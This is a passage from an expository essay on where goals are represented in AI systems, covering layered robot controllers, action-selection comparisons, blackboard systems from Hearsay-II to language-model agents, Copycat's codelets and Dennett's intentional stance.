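Gat also calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever retrieving a can without a fault. By contrast, Tooth, a small robot that picked up foam cups and carried them to a light bulb, ran dozens of trials without failing, as did Rocky III, an outdoor robot that used Tooth's control method. Gat concedes that the comparison is a little unfair to Herbert, because finding cans with a laser scanner was a much more ambitious task. Tooth and Rocky III were not taskable either.

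At least three groups then arrived at much the same solution, more or less independently. After his work on Herbert, Connell led a group that used subsumption for the middle layer of a larger system. Peter Bonasso's group used Gapps for that layer, and Gat used a language for carrying out plans step by step.

Gat calls the layers the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller contains simple behaviours, such as following a wall, that link sensors closely to motors and keep almost no memory. The sequencer selects which of these behaviours should run, supplies settings such as a heading, and keeps a record of what has happened. The deliberator handles slow computations, such as searching for a route. It may send the sequencer a complete plan or only respond to its queries. Gat reasons that stored information can go out of date, so each layer should store only what it can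 track or predict reliably. Behaviours in the controller should also be able to detect that they have failed, so that a higher layer can try something else.

Gat's robot Alfred used this design in a contest in 1993. In one event it had to find a way out of a furnished office and across an area full of boxes. In another it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it to a given place. Alfred had an accurate map of the maze but no information about its starting position. It found a wall, followed it, and recorded the sequence of turns until the deliberator could match the sequence to one place on the map. It then searched the places where the coffeepot might be and drove to the destination. Alfred had no coffeepot sensor, so people had to tell it when one was nearby. It came second in the office event and was the only robot to finish the coffeepot event. One person wrote all the code specific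 to the contest in three days.

In the maze, someone could change Alfred's destination without touching its wall-following code, which didn't refer to coffee. But the controller also had its own goal of avoiding collisions. A safety routine ran all the time, slowing the robot near obstacles and stopping it when a collision was close. It would have worked the same way for any delivery point. Reading only the deliberator's goal would have shown where Alfred was heading, but not that it would stop to avoid hitting a box on the way.

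### A contest between ways of choosing

Toby Tyrrell built a simulated world to compare ways of choosing actions. A small male animal in this world has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs and herds, keep itself clean, sleep in its den at night, and find and court mates. It often misperceives anything that isn't right next to it, and at night it is blind. Tyrrell measured success by how many times the animal mated in its life. He tested the methods in a standard world and three variants, which changed how well the animal could perceive, navigate or control its movements.

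Tyrrell's 29-module version of Maes's network did badly, and he had to repair it repeatedly. Maes's original rules divide the activation from a goal or an observed fact among all the modules that share it, so those modules got too little and the animal never chose to clean itself. After Tyrrell removed this division, modules that served several goals were at a disadvantage, because the network also divided what each module received by the number of its inputs. When he removed most of this second division, "approach perceived food" won nearly every time, because so many other modules passed activation back to it.

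Tyrrell traced the trouble to how activation from goals travels. Three modules for eating different foods all pass activation back to "approach perceived food", but it all comes from the same hunger, so adding it up counts the hunger three times. The module "explore" also receives activation from several modules, but adding it up makes sense there because it comes from hunger, thirst and the drive to mate. Goals are explicit where they enter Maes's network, but the links carry only an amount of activation and don't record which goal it came from, so the two cases can't be distinguished further back in the network.

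A compromise between dividing and not dividing didn't fix the network. The animal often approached water when it could have eaten food right beside it, even though it was about equally hungry and thirsty. Tyrrell tried many parameter settings, but none fixed any of these faults. He later argued against the network in a separate article, *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (Tyrrell, 1994). A much simpler scheme, which calculates the strength of each drive and acts on the strongest, averaged 6.23 matings across the four worlds.

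An extended version of a network by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton performed best in Tyrrell's tests. Its parts all run continuously and in parallel, and each passes its preferences down towards the possible actions. The network makes no choice until these preferences reach the actions, so it can pick a compromise that serves several needs at once. Tyrrell considered this scheme nearly optimal.

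Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares a fully parallel system with Edmund, which is designed to ignore much of the available information. Edmund has a list of drives in a fixed order of priority, and each drive may have a condition that triggers it. On every cycle, Edmund selects the highest-priority triggered drive and carries out one step of its plan. Fleeing from predators comes first and mating second. Heading home in the evening and looking around for predators come next, and each pauses for at least five cycles after acting so that lower drives get a turn.

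Bryson's first version had only one drive. The animal copulated if a mate it had already courted was present, courted if any other mate was present, and otherwise looked for a mate. On average it lived less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, which already beat Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Bryson then added the other drives one at a time. The table gives the average number of matings for the finished version and for Tyrrell's parallel scheme, first with the original food supply and then with much less food.

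| World | Edmund, original food | Parallel scheme, original food | Edmund, scarce food | Parallel scheme, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 (perception) | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 (navigation) | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 (movement) | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund won clearly in three of the four worlds and lost clearly in variant 3, where activities such as running and mating used less energy. Its overall lead was statistically significant when food was scarce, but not with the original food supply. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 numerical thresholds compared to the parallel scheme's 264 weights. Bryson concludes that finding a workable design is the main bottleneck in building such agents, and that ignoring some information makes the search easier.

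Some of Edmund's lead may come from better tuning, so the contest doesn't show that focused attention is better in general. Bryson set Edmund's six most critical thresholds by running 4,400 trials with random values and retesting the best, which raised its average score by 25 per cent. She also revised the plan after seeing it lose in variant 3. Tyrrell had tuned his mechanisms by hand, spending about the same time on each, and he considered such comparisons fairly weak evidence. The poor score of Maes's network is harder to attribute to tuning, because Tyrrell could explain why its faults persisted at every setting he tried.

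The score also measures how well an animal balances a fixed set of needs, and neither researcher tested how easily someone could replace one of them. Edmund's design suggests that this would be fairly easy, since each drive is a separate entry in a list. Deleting the mating entry would leave an animal that eats, hides and sleeps but never courts. That entry consists of three steps in order of priority, two of which have conditions for when to act, and it doesn't describe mating as an outcome to bring about. Edmund's designer can therefore switch off a whole competence in one place, which Connell could not do with Herbert's gripping, even though no goal representation is stored there.

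## Why did blackboard systems acquire explicit goals?

Herbert's modules worked together because each could sense what the others had done to the arm and the can. The specialist programs in a blackboard system also work together without addressing one another, but they do so by reading and changing a shared store in the computer. An engineer looking for a goal can list everything in that store at any moment. In Hearsay-II, one of the first such systems, the list would have contained many guesses about sounds and words but no description of what the guesses were for. Within ten years, designers had added separate blackboards for goals and strategies.

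A group at Carnegie-Mellon University developed Hearsay-II between 1973 and 1976 to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that the main difficulty was uncertainty. A listener who can't tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four possible readings of "tell Bob brings". Hearsay-II therefore keeps many rival guesses, called hypotheses, until other evidence favours one.

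The blackboard sorts hypotheses into levels, which include segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each hypothesis has a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100.

Every knowledge source has a condition and an action. The condition specifies which changes on the blackboard the knowledge source can use. For example, a new syllable triggers the program that looks for words. The triggered action joins a queue. A scheduler gives every waiting action a priority, runs the one with the highest, and repeats. The priority depends mainly on the hypotheses that triggered the action, what the action is likely to add, and how good the existing hypotheses are for that stretch of sound.

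### From sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues trace how the system processes one spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. One knowledge source cuts the signal into segments and estimates which speech sound each might be. Another groups the segments into likely syllables. A third, called MOW, searches the 1,011-word vocabulary for words containing those syllables and posts 90 of them. Only four are correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman".

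The next knowledge source looks for words that could be adjacent and posts four promising fragments. Two are correct: "are" at the start of the question and "and Feldman" at the end. The other two, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin", are wrong. A parser confirms that all four could occur in a grammatical question.

The system then extends the phrase "and Feldman" backwards. A knowledge source called PREDICT lists the 100 words that the grammar allows in front of it. Another, VERIFY, compares each word with the sound and rejects 76. The best of the rest is "Feigenbaum", which MOW hadn't posted, and a third knowledge source, CONCAT, joins it to the phrase. The same three knowledge sources then try "by", "about", "cite" and "not" in front of "Feigenbaum", and "by" is the best of the four.

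The word "any" fits before "by" and is also the last word of "are any", a phrase the system has meanwhile built from the start of the question. CONCAT detects the overlap and merges the two phrases into a complete sentence.

Once the complete sentence appears, a knowledge source called STOP discards several dozen competing candidates that are unlikely to lead to a better one. The search continues with the remaining candidates, such as "are Reddy cited by" and "are you regularly", until it stops making progress, and STOP then accepts the complete sentence. A final program turns this sentence into a database command that narrows an earlier list to articles by the two authors.

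### Which part aims at understanding?

The triggers alone don't specify the aim. MOW responds to syllables the same way whether or not the resulting words help form a sentence. The levels give the work a direction, because small units combine into larger ones, but they don't determine which of the many possible combinations to build.

The scheduler is a better candidate for where the goal lives. Erman and colleagues write that its priorities estimate each action's usefulness "in fulfilling the overall system goal of recognizing the utterance". The scheduler bases these estimates on ratings, lengths and times, without a description of the finished sentence. For instance, "Feigenbaum" looked more promising than "Reddy" because it was much longer, even though its credibility was lower (80 against 85).

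In one experiment, the researchers removed the scheduler's ranking and ran every triggered action in each cycle. The share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 29 to 48 per cent, and processing took more than twice as long. The system still got about half the sentences exactly right, so its tendency to produce correct sentences can't come from the ranking alone.

STOP comes closest to having a goal representation. It tests whether a phrase runs from the question's start marker to its end marker, and whether the phrase's rating is high enough. Unlike Alexander's blue-shooting robot, Hearsay-II therefore compares its results with a description of a finished job. But the test doesn't guide the search until a complete sentence exists. When Hearsay-II had only "and Feldman", STOP didn't signal to the other programs that the beginning was missing. The aim of understanding the question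 is spread over the triggers, levels, priorities and stopping rule, and only the stopping rule describes the outcome.

Hearsay-II did post a few entries that its designers called goals. The knowledge source WORD-CTL wrote "goal hypotheses" on the blackboard that stated how many words the program MOW should try to find in each stretch of sound, and it could change them if the search stagnated. These were goal representations, but they described how much work one program should do.

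The researchers could change the search strategy without rewriting the programs that recognized words. They could make the whole system work from left to right by altering WORD-CTL to post goals only for the start of the question. In a separate comparison, a left-to-right search got 53 per cent of sentences wrong, against 33 per cent for a search that could start anywhere.

HARPY, a less flexible rival from the same university, misunderstood 5 per cent of its test sentences, against 9 per cent for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third of the computing power. It compiled the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciations into one network of 15,000 nodes, much as Kaelbling's compiler later turned goals into a circuit. Compiling took 13 hours, but searching the network was then simple and fast. Erman and colleagues concluded that choosing each step during a run is worth the extra computation when nobody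 knows an adequate fixed procedure for the task.

### A second blackboard for goals

The scheduler's short-term focus caused more trouble when researchers applied the blackboard design to other problems. *Unifying Data-Directed and Goal-Directed Control* (Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka, 1982) identifies two faults. The scheduler considered only the immediate effect of each action, so it couldn't favour a step that had little value in itself but would make a valuable one possible. And when a knowledge source lacked some of the information it needed, the system didn't record what was missing, so it couldn't give priority to another knowledge source that might supply it.

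To fix this, they added a second blackboard with the same layout as the first. The first holds hypotheses about the world, and the second holds goals. Each goal is a request for a hypothesis of a certain kind, in a certain region, with a minimum credibility.

Corkill and colleagues argue that triggering a knowledge source (KS) always meant both that the KS might be able to run and that running it might be desirable to achieve "the goal implicit in the output of the KS". They made that goal explicit by splitting the trigger in two. A change on the first blackboard now produces a goal, and a new component called the planner looks up which knowledge sources could achieve it. The planner can also break a goal into subgoals.

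They tried this in a system that tracks vehicles from the signals they give off. It combines signals into groups, groups into vehicle positions, and positions into tracks. When a weak signal arrives, the planner posts a goal to build a group from it and queues the program that could do so. Because the signal is doubtful, the program gets a low priority and waits.

Stronger signals elsewhere then produce a fairly credible track. The planner posts a goal to extend this track, and a subgoal to find a signal in the area where the vehicle should have gone next. The weak signal is already in that area, so the planner links the waiting program to the new goal. This raises the program's priority, and the system examines the signal when it might otherwise have left it until much later.

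A subgoal on the goal blackboard stays linked to the goal it came from, so an engineer can find out why a minor action has become urgent. The activation in Maes's later robot networks doesn't keep that link.

Keeping goals separate from hypotheses also prevents one knowledge source from mistaking another's prediction for real data. This mistake can happen when a system with a single blackboard directs its search by posting predictions as hypotheses. A goal to find a vehicle somewhere can't serve as evidence that the vehicle is there. Goals can also leave unimportant details vague, whereas a system that posts predictions as hypotheses may have to write out many specific versions.

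Corkill and colleagues tested the design on a scene with one real vehicle and one false "ghost" track nearby. The real vehicle's signals were strong at both ends of its path but weak in the middle, while the ghost's were of medium strength throughout. The system needed 54 runs of knowledge sources to construct the whole correct track without subgoals, but only 28 with them, because it wasted less effort combining real signals with false ones. This was a single simple scenario, and the count leaves out the planner's own work, so the test doesn't show how much computing time the subgoals saved.

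An operator can also post goals from outside the system to steer it towards a particular kind of solution. With the vehicle tracker, for example, the operator could ask for tracks in one area before another without altering any of the programs that interpret signals.

### Posting the strategy

Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1 (1985), developed at Stanford, also recorded its strategy for choosing actions on a blackboard. It treats choosing the next action as a separate problem, which specialist programs called knowledge sources can help solve. Some knowledge sources work on the task and write on the ordinary blackboard. Control knowledge sources write on a control blackboard, where a broad strategy may lead to a series of narrower focuses. The scheduler rates all the waiting actions by how well they fit the strategy and focuses currently on the control blackboard.

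PROTEAN, a program built on BB1, works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from laboratory measurements. One strategy might be to position the large, rigid pieces first and fit the others around them. A control knowledge source posts the strategy and then a focus on one piece, and actions that help place that piece get higher ratings. When the piece is in position, another focus can replace the first.

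Such an entry describes which actions to prefer, so it doesn't always describe a desired situation. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987) extended BB1 to goal-directed reasoning, in which the system favours an action because of what it will make possible later. BB1 could then combine planning in advance, taking opportunities as they arose, and reasoning backwards from a goal.

The control blackboard made a system's behaviour easier to explain. In Hearsay-II, the only justification available for the scheduler's choice of action was a number. In BB1, a user can trace an action to the focus it served, and the focus to the strategy behind it.

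Explicit goals also made the behaviour easier to correct. Hearsay-II's designers set some of the scheduler's priorities by watching practice runs, and left them unchanged during tests. In BB1, a control knowledge source can replace a strategy that isn't working, and the new strategy affects the next choice of action.

These benefits require computing time that could otherwise be used to work on the protein, as well as labour to write the control knowledge. In experiments that varied PROTEAN's control knowledge and timed the results, the extra reasoning still proved useful. Carver and Lesser (1993), in *A Planner for the Control of Problem-Solving Systems*, went further and used a hierarchy of goals, plans and subgoals to determine which pieces of control advice apply at any moment. This hierarchy becomes more useful as the amount of advice in a system grows.

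Correcting the strategy changes which actions run, but not what those actions do. If a knowledge source misreads a measurement, it will make the same mistake under any strategy that lets it run. Someone who inspects the control blackboard will see why the system chose that knowledge source, but may not see that it is faulty.

### Blackboards made of language models

In 2025, researchers began to build blackboard systems whose knowledge sources are language-model agents. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers questions whose data must be found in a large collection of files. A main agent receives the question. Several helpers have each studied a different group of files, and another can search the web.

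When the main agent needs something, it posts a request in ordinary language without addressing it to anyone. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. In one case, three of eight helpers replied, and together they covered every file the question required. The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so the helpers don't influence one another. The main agent decides which replies to use and when to give its final answer, within a limit of ten actions.

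For comparison, Salemi and colleagues built a version in which the main agent assigns work to helpers by name. The table gives average scores across three sets of test questions.

| Language model | Main agent assigns work | Helpers volunteer | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% | 19% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% | 14% |

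Volunteering helped with all four models, but the largest relative gain, which came from the weakest model, was about three percentage points. The advantage was greater in some of the larger collections. On astronomy questions, with 1,556 files to search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8.5 to 18 per cent. A main agent that assigns work has to know which helper has the right files, which presumably gets harder as the collection grows.

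The blackboard version took about as long as the other version but cost around 1.8 times as much per question because it processed more text. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from consulting every helper about every request.

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that is closer to Hearsay-II. It answers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. A language model called the control unit reads the question and the blackboard and selects which agents act next. Some agents are experts generated for the question, and others have fixed jobs such as planning, criticizing or deleting redundant messages. An agent called the decider can end the process when it judges that the blackboard contains enough for an answer. Otherwise the process ends after four rounds, every agent proposes an answer,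 and the system picks the answer most similar to the others.

This blackboard system averaged 81.7 per cent across six sets of questions, compared with 80.6 per cent for the best of three systems with a fixed pattern of collaboration and 80.1 per cent for a single model reasoning step by step. On one of the two mathematics sets, the single model scored 76.4 per cent and the blackboard system 72.8 per cent.

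Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let the agents decide whether to respond. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of the three sets, but the agents used roughly three to four and a half times as much text. Removing the ranking of actions from Hearsay-II, by contrast, had made its answers much worse. One likely reason is that a language-model agent can read the whole blackboard and judge whether it has anything to add, whereas Hearsay-II's knowledge sources reacted to narrow triggers.

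Other work on language-model agents uses a shared store. *ARIADNE* (2026) applies the blackboard design to writing programs for coding competitions. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how such agents communicate, calls the blackboard a "centralized information repository".

In these systems, the task is usually written as text, while the blackboard decentralizes, to varying degrees, the choice of which agent acts. Salemi and colleagues' main agent has the user's question in its prompt and writes its requests in words, and Han and Zhang's control unit receives the question every time it selects agents. A user can therefore read the stated goal and change it by rewriting a sentence, but this doesn't remove any biases in the group of agents or reveal which agent caused a failure.

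## How does a codelet model reach an answer that no codelet seeks?

Each agent on a language-model blackboard can read a whole request and judge whether to answer it. Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed from 1983 onwards, solves analogy puzzles with codelets that are far too small to do that. One of its ancestors is Pandemonium, which Oliver Selfridge presented in 1958 as a scheme for recognizing patterns such as letters. It uses simple processes called demons, each of which detects one feature, such as a horizontal bar. A second set has one demon per letter, which signals more strongly when more of that letter's features are detected. A final demon picks the strongest signal. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky extended the idea to thought in general, attributing it to individually mindless agents. Copycat has no equivalent of Pandemonium's final demon.

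In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change *ijk* in the same way. Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because they take the rule to be "replace the rightmost letter by its alphabetic successor". But *ijd* also follows a rule ("replace the rightmost letter by *d*"), and so does leaving *ijk* alone ("replace every *c* by *d*"). Copycat's designers could not check its answers the way Hearsay-II's designers could check its output against what the speaker had said, because *ijl* is better only by a standard of taste that most people happen to share.

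### Workspace, Slipnet, Coderack and temperature

The Workspace holds the three strings of letters and everything the program builds on them. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) compares it to Hearsay-II's blackboard. At the start, the Workspace contains only each letter's identity and labels for the leftmost and rightmost letters. Codelets then add structures. A bond joins two neighbouring letters that are the same or adjacent in the alphabet. A group turns a run of bonded letters into one object, and a bridge links objects in different strings that play similar roles.

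The Slipnet is a network of about 60 concepts, including the letters, "leftmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite". A concept's activation jumps when codelets build an instance of it in the Workspace, spreads to neighbouring concepts, and then decays. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can stand in for the other, a substitution Hofstadter and Mitchell call slippage. The link between "leftmost" and "rightmost" is labelled "opposite", and so is the link between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links with that label shorten, so one slippage of this kind makes others more likely. Each concept also has a fixed depth, a number for how abstract it is. The activation of deep concepts decays slowly, and they resist slippage.

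Codelets wait in the Coderack, each with an urgency that sets its chance of running next. If only three are waiting, with urgencies of 60, 30 and 10, their chances at a middling temperature might be 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Hearsay-II would always have run the most urgent one. Hofstadter and Mitchell object that this policy would shut out any line of enquiry made up of many low-urgency codelets, even if together they held most of the total urgency.

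Building one bond takes several codelets. One may detect that two neighbouring letters are the same and propose a bond, another estimates how well the bond would fit the existing structures, and a third builds it. Codelets can post others to follow up their work, and active concepts post codelets that search for more instances of those concepts. The program also keeps adding general-purpose codelets that search for anything of interest.

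Temperature measures how poorly the structures fit together, on a scale from 0 to 100. It starts at 100, because nothing has been built yet, and falls as codelets add strong structures that are consistent with one another. It also controls how random the program's choices are. If one object has twice the weight of another, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it at a middling temperature. At a high temperature the two are almost equally likely to be chosen, and at a low one the odds are much better than 2 to 1. One way to get this effect is to raise both weights to a power that rises as the temperature falls. Powers of ½, 1 and 3 turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 1.4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 8 to 1.

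Copycat's temperature is similar to the one in simulated annealing, a search technique in which the temperature falls on a fixed schedule. But Copycat's temperature depends on the state of the Workspace, so it rises again when structures break.

### How *ijk* becomes *ijl*

A run on *ijk* starts with only general-purpose codelets. One may detect that *j* follows *i* in the alphabet, and others then test and build a bond between the two letters. The bond activates the concept "successor", which posts codelets to search for more bonds of that type. They soon connect *j* to *k*, *a* to *b*, and *b* to *c*. Each string can now become a group that runs from left to right.

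Meanwhile, other codelets build bridges from *a* to *i*, *b* to *j* and *c* to *k*. They link *c* and *k* because both are rightmost. Another codelet compares *abc* with *abd* and fills in the template "Replace … by …". It chooses among descriptions at random but favours abstract ones, so the rule is usually "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".

Codelets that try to produce an answer run throughout, but they rarely succeed until the temperature is low. The one that succeeds translates the rule using any slippages in the bridges. Here the bridges contain no slippages, so the rule stays the same, and applying it to *ijk* gives *ijl*. The letter *l* plays no part in the run until this last step. Although the final codelet tries to produce an answer, no codelet seeks *ijl* in particular.

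### A snag at the end of the alphabet

The same rule fails for *xyz*, because *z* has no successor. Many people answer *xya*, but Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat an alphabet that doesn't wrap around, so that the program would have to deal with an impasse.

*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) follows one run on this puzzle. At first it goes like a run on *ijk*. The temperature drops to 76 after codelets build a bridge from *c* to *z*, then almost to zero as they build the remaining bridges and groups. An answer codelet then translates the rule, tries to take the successor of *z*, and fails.

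The failure returns the temperature to 100 and strongly activates the concept that caused it, the letter *z*. Activation spreads from *z* to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet". At such a high temperature, even good structures break easily, and the bridge from *a* to *x* soon breaks. After several failed attempts, codelets propose a bridge from *a* to *z*. It needs two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". On most runs, this bridge never forms or soon breaks.

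In this run it survived, and codelets rebuilt *xyz* as a group that runs backwards through the alphabet from *z*. The temperature fell to 60 and then much lower. The slippages turned the rule into "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives *wyz*. Many people find this answer insightful because it treats the two strings as mirror images, one at each end of the alphabet.

When the obvious approach hit a snag, the program only made its choices more random and drew attention to *z*. It did not look for a mirror image. The symmetry came from links already in the Slipnet, together with some luck.

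### What the program answers over many runs

Copycat makes so many choices at random that it gives different answers on different runs. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, ran it about 650 times on the puzzle "If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *mrrjjj* become?" The table lists its nine answers, starting with the most frequent.

| Answer | How it comes about | Average final temperature |
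|---|---|---|
| *mrrkkk* | The last group moves on by one letter | 42 |
| *mrrjjk* | Only the last letter moves on | 52 |
| *mrrjjjj* | The last group grows by one | 14 |
| *mrrjkk* | The last two *j*'s count as a group | 49 |
| *nrrjjj* | The *c* corresponds to the *m* | 40 |
| *mrrjjd* | The last letter becomes *d* | 56 |
| *mrrjjj* | Every *c* becomes *d*, but there are none | 65 |
| *mrrddd* | The last group becomes *d*'s | 54 |
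| *drrjjj* | The first letter becomes *d* | 56 |

The answer with by far the lowest temperature, *mrrjjjj*, depends on the lengths of the groups. They are 1, 2 and 3, an increasing sequence like *abc*, so the analogous change is to 1, 2 and 4. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) reports a later set of 1,000 runs, in which the program answered *mrrkkk* 705 times, with an average final temperature of 43, and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times, with an average of 21. Mitchell takes an answer's frequency as a rough measure of how obvious it is to the program, and its temperature as a measure of how highly the program rates it.

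Copycat's answers partly match people's. In *Competing Models of Analogy*, Burns and Holyoak (1994) report that Copycat and college students had the same three most common answers for *kji*: *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji*. For *xyz*, Copycat most often answered *xyd*, followed by *wyz*, while people who had been told not to answer *xya* most often gave *wyz*.

### Where is the aim of finding a good analogy?

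Hofstadter and Mitchell write that Copycat has "an overall goal-oriented quality". They add that a long series of codelet actions can look like a drive towards a particular goal, but that this is "the outsider's subjective interpretation". These remarks are compatible if the program is biased towards good analogies in general but not towards any particular answer. In that case, its designers must have built the general bias into some part of the program.

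Urgencies determine which codelets run, but they can't account for the goal on their own, because each rates only one small job and a badly timed codelet can undo good work. In a run on *mrrjjj* that Mitchell describes, codelets had just joined the three groups into a single sequence of lengths when another codelet replaced the bridge from *c* to the group *jjj* with a bridge from *c* to the last *j*. If the run had stopped then, the answer would have been *mrrjjk*. But *a* and *b* still had bridges to whole groups, so a bridge from *c* to a group fitted better, and codelets soon restored it. The run ended with *mrrjjjj* at a temperature of 11. The urgencies helped restore the bridge only because they depend on how well structures fit together, so the standard for a good fit must come from elsewhere.

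Much of that standard is in the Slipnet. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave concepts such as "opposite" a high depth because they had noticed that the best insights often involve such concepts. Their taste in analogies is therefore stored as a set of numbers, which are the same for every puzzle. The links matter too, since Copycat could not have made the slippage that led it to *wyz* without the one between "first" and "last".

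Results from ACME, a rival program that Burns and Holyoak tested on the same puzzles, are some evidence that the concepts matter more than the codelets. ACME has no codelets and makes no random choices. It lists all the possible matches between two situations, and a network then settles on the most coherent set. Using only concepts that Copycat also has, it answered *kjh* for *kji*. When Burns and Holyoak set it in advance to match the start of one string with the end of the other, it answered *lji*.

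Burns and Holyoak also disabled parts of ACME's knowledge. When they removed the facts that tied *k* and *j* to their places in the alphabet, it answered *kjj*. When they replaced its knowledge of successors and predecessors with bare letter names, it answered *xyd* for *xyz*. These are all common Copycat answers, so a program can reach them without codelets if it has similar concepts and a preference for coherent matches. But Burns and Holyoak had to choose the settings for each answer by hand, while Copycat's codelets find the different interpretations themselves.

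Temperature is the strongest candidate for a central evaluation. It sums up the whole Workspace in one number, which affects which codelet runs, which of two rival structures wins and whether an answer codelet succeeds. It also pushes the program towards coherence without a plan, because poor structures break more easily while it is high and good ones become harder to dislodge as it falls. In fargonauts' *Copycat*, a Python version of the program, temperature even has its own file, with 175 of the nearly 5,000 lines of code. Minsky allowed the description of a goal to consist of a single property, and coherence could be that property. By that standard, the temperature formula is a minimal goal representation, much like a thermostat's setting.

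One can reply that temperature doesn't describe any particular answer. In the table, *mrrddd*, *mrrjjd* and *drrjjj* have nearly the same temperature although they have little else in common. In the run on *xyz*, the temperature was close to zero just before the snag, when the program's interpretation was highly coherent but couldn't produce an answer. Hofstadter and Mitchell didn't design temperature to grade answers, and they realized that it could only long after they had built it. A high temperature makes a run less likely to stop, but it doesn't keep Copycat running until it reaches the best answer it could find, and 705 of the 1,000 runs ended with *mrrkkk*.

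This reply shows that Copycat doesn't store its answer in advance, but a program can evaluate its structures centrally without a stored answer. Copycat does this with its temperature formula, even though its search is decentralized. The formula depends on the strengths of structures, which depend partly on the depth and activation of concepts, so its standards come from other parts of the program. Someone who wanted Copycat to prefer literal answers such as *ijd* would probably have to change the depths and the preference for abstract rules, but not the temperature formula.

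The stopping rule also requires an answer, so a run can end only when an answer codelet has a rule that it can translate and apply. *xyz* failed this test even though every other measure looked good. Hearsay-II's STOP program tested for a complete sentence with a high enough rating. Copycat's stopping test is looser because the temperature only changes the odds of stopping, so a run can end with a poor answer.

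### Metacat and LIDA

Copycat keeps no record of how it reached an answer, so it can't explain why one analogy is better than another. *Metacat* (Marshall, 1999), a doctoral thesis that Hofstadter supervised, extends the program to monitor its own processing. Metacat keeps a log of the main events in a run and a longer-term memory of past answers and snags. It also stores themes, which are explicit descriptions of the ideas behind an interpretation, such as that two strings run in opposite directions. In Copycat, the pressure to see things a certain way is spread over urgencies, activations and link lengths.

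Some of Metacat's codelets check the log for signs that the program is repeating itself. If it keeps hitting the same snag, it can turn the themes responsible into negative pressure, which weakens the structures that fit them. A user can also give Metacat an answer and have it work backwards to a justification. It then stores the answer from the start and searches for an interpretation that leads to it, so on these runs a codelet model does represent a particular goal.

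LIDA, which Stan Franklin and colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, uses codelets to model a complete agent that must keep choosing what to do. In short, repeated cycles, codelets select parts of the current situation and form coalitions, which compete for attention. The model broadcasts the winning coalition's content to all its other parts. This brings in relevant behaviours, and a behaviour network adapted from Maes's chooses one of them. Built-in drives supply activation to this network. The job of LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was to find new postings for US Navy sailors and negotiate with them by email.

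Copycat's only standing concern is coherence, so it doesn't need a way to rank competing concerns. An agent like IDA has to satisfy both the Navy's requirements and the sailors' preferences, so its designers made these concerns explicit as drives with adjustable strengths. Codelets determine what the agent attends to, and the drives then help determine how it responds.

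## Is the goal in the machine, its surroundings, its maker or the observer?

Connell wrote that Herbert's only goal was to collect and return empty soda cans, although no part of its arm controller described that outcome. Philosophers disagree about what could make such a statement true. Some of their answers lead to different predictions about what a machine will do, while others differ only in terminology.

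### A description that works

Daniel Dennett argues that a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. He calls this the intentional stance. An observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs. The observer could also predict from physics or from how the designer meant the parts to work. Someone playing chess against a computer has no time for either method, but can safely assume that the program will take an undefended queen.

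In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett repeated a remark that the designer of one chess program made about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark would help anyone preparing to play against it. The rival explicitly represented many things, but no line of its code was a rule to get the queen out early. The habit came from how its routines interacted.

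For example, suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position by the number of squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares, more than any other piece can, but at the start of a game its own side's pieces block it. Moves that free the queen therefore score well, and the program tends to make them early, although nobody wrote a rule about queens.

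Critics object that the intentional stance attributes goals to too many things, since one can perfectly predict what a lectern will do by assuming that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that this assumption doesn't improve the prediction, whereas a chess player could hardly predict a program's moves without assuming that it wants to win.

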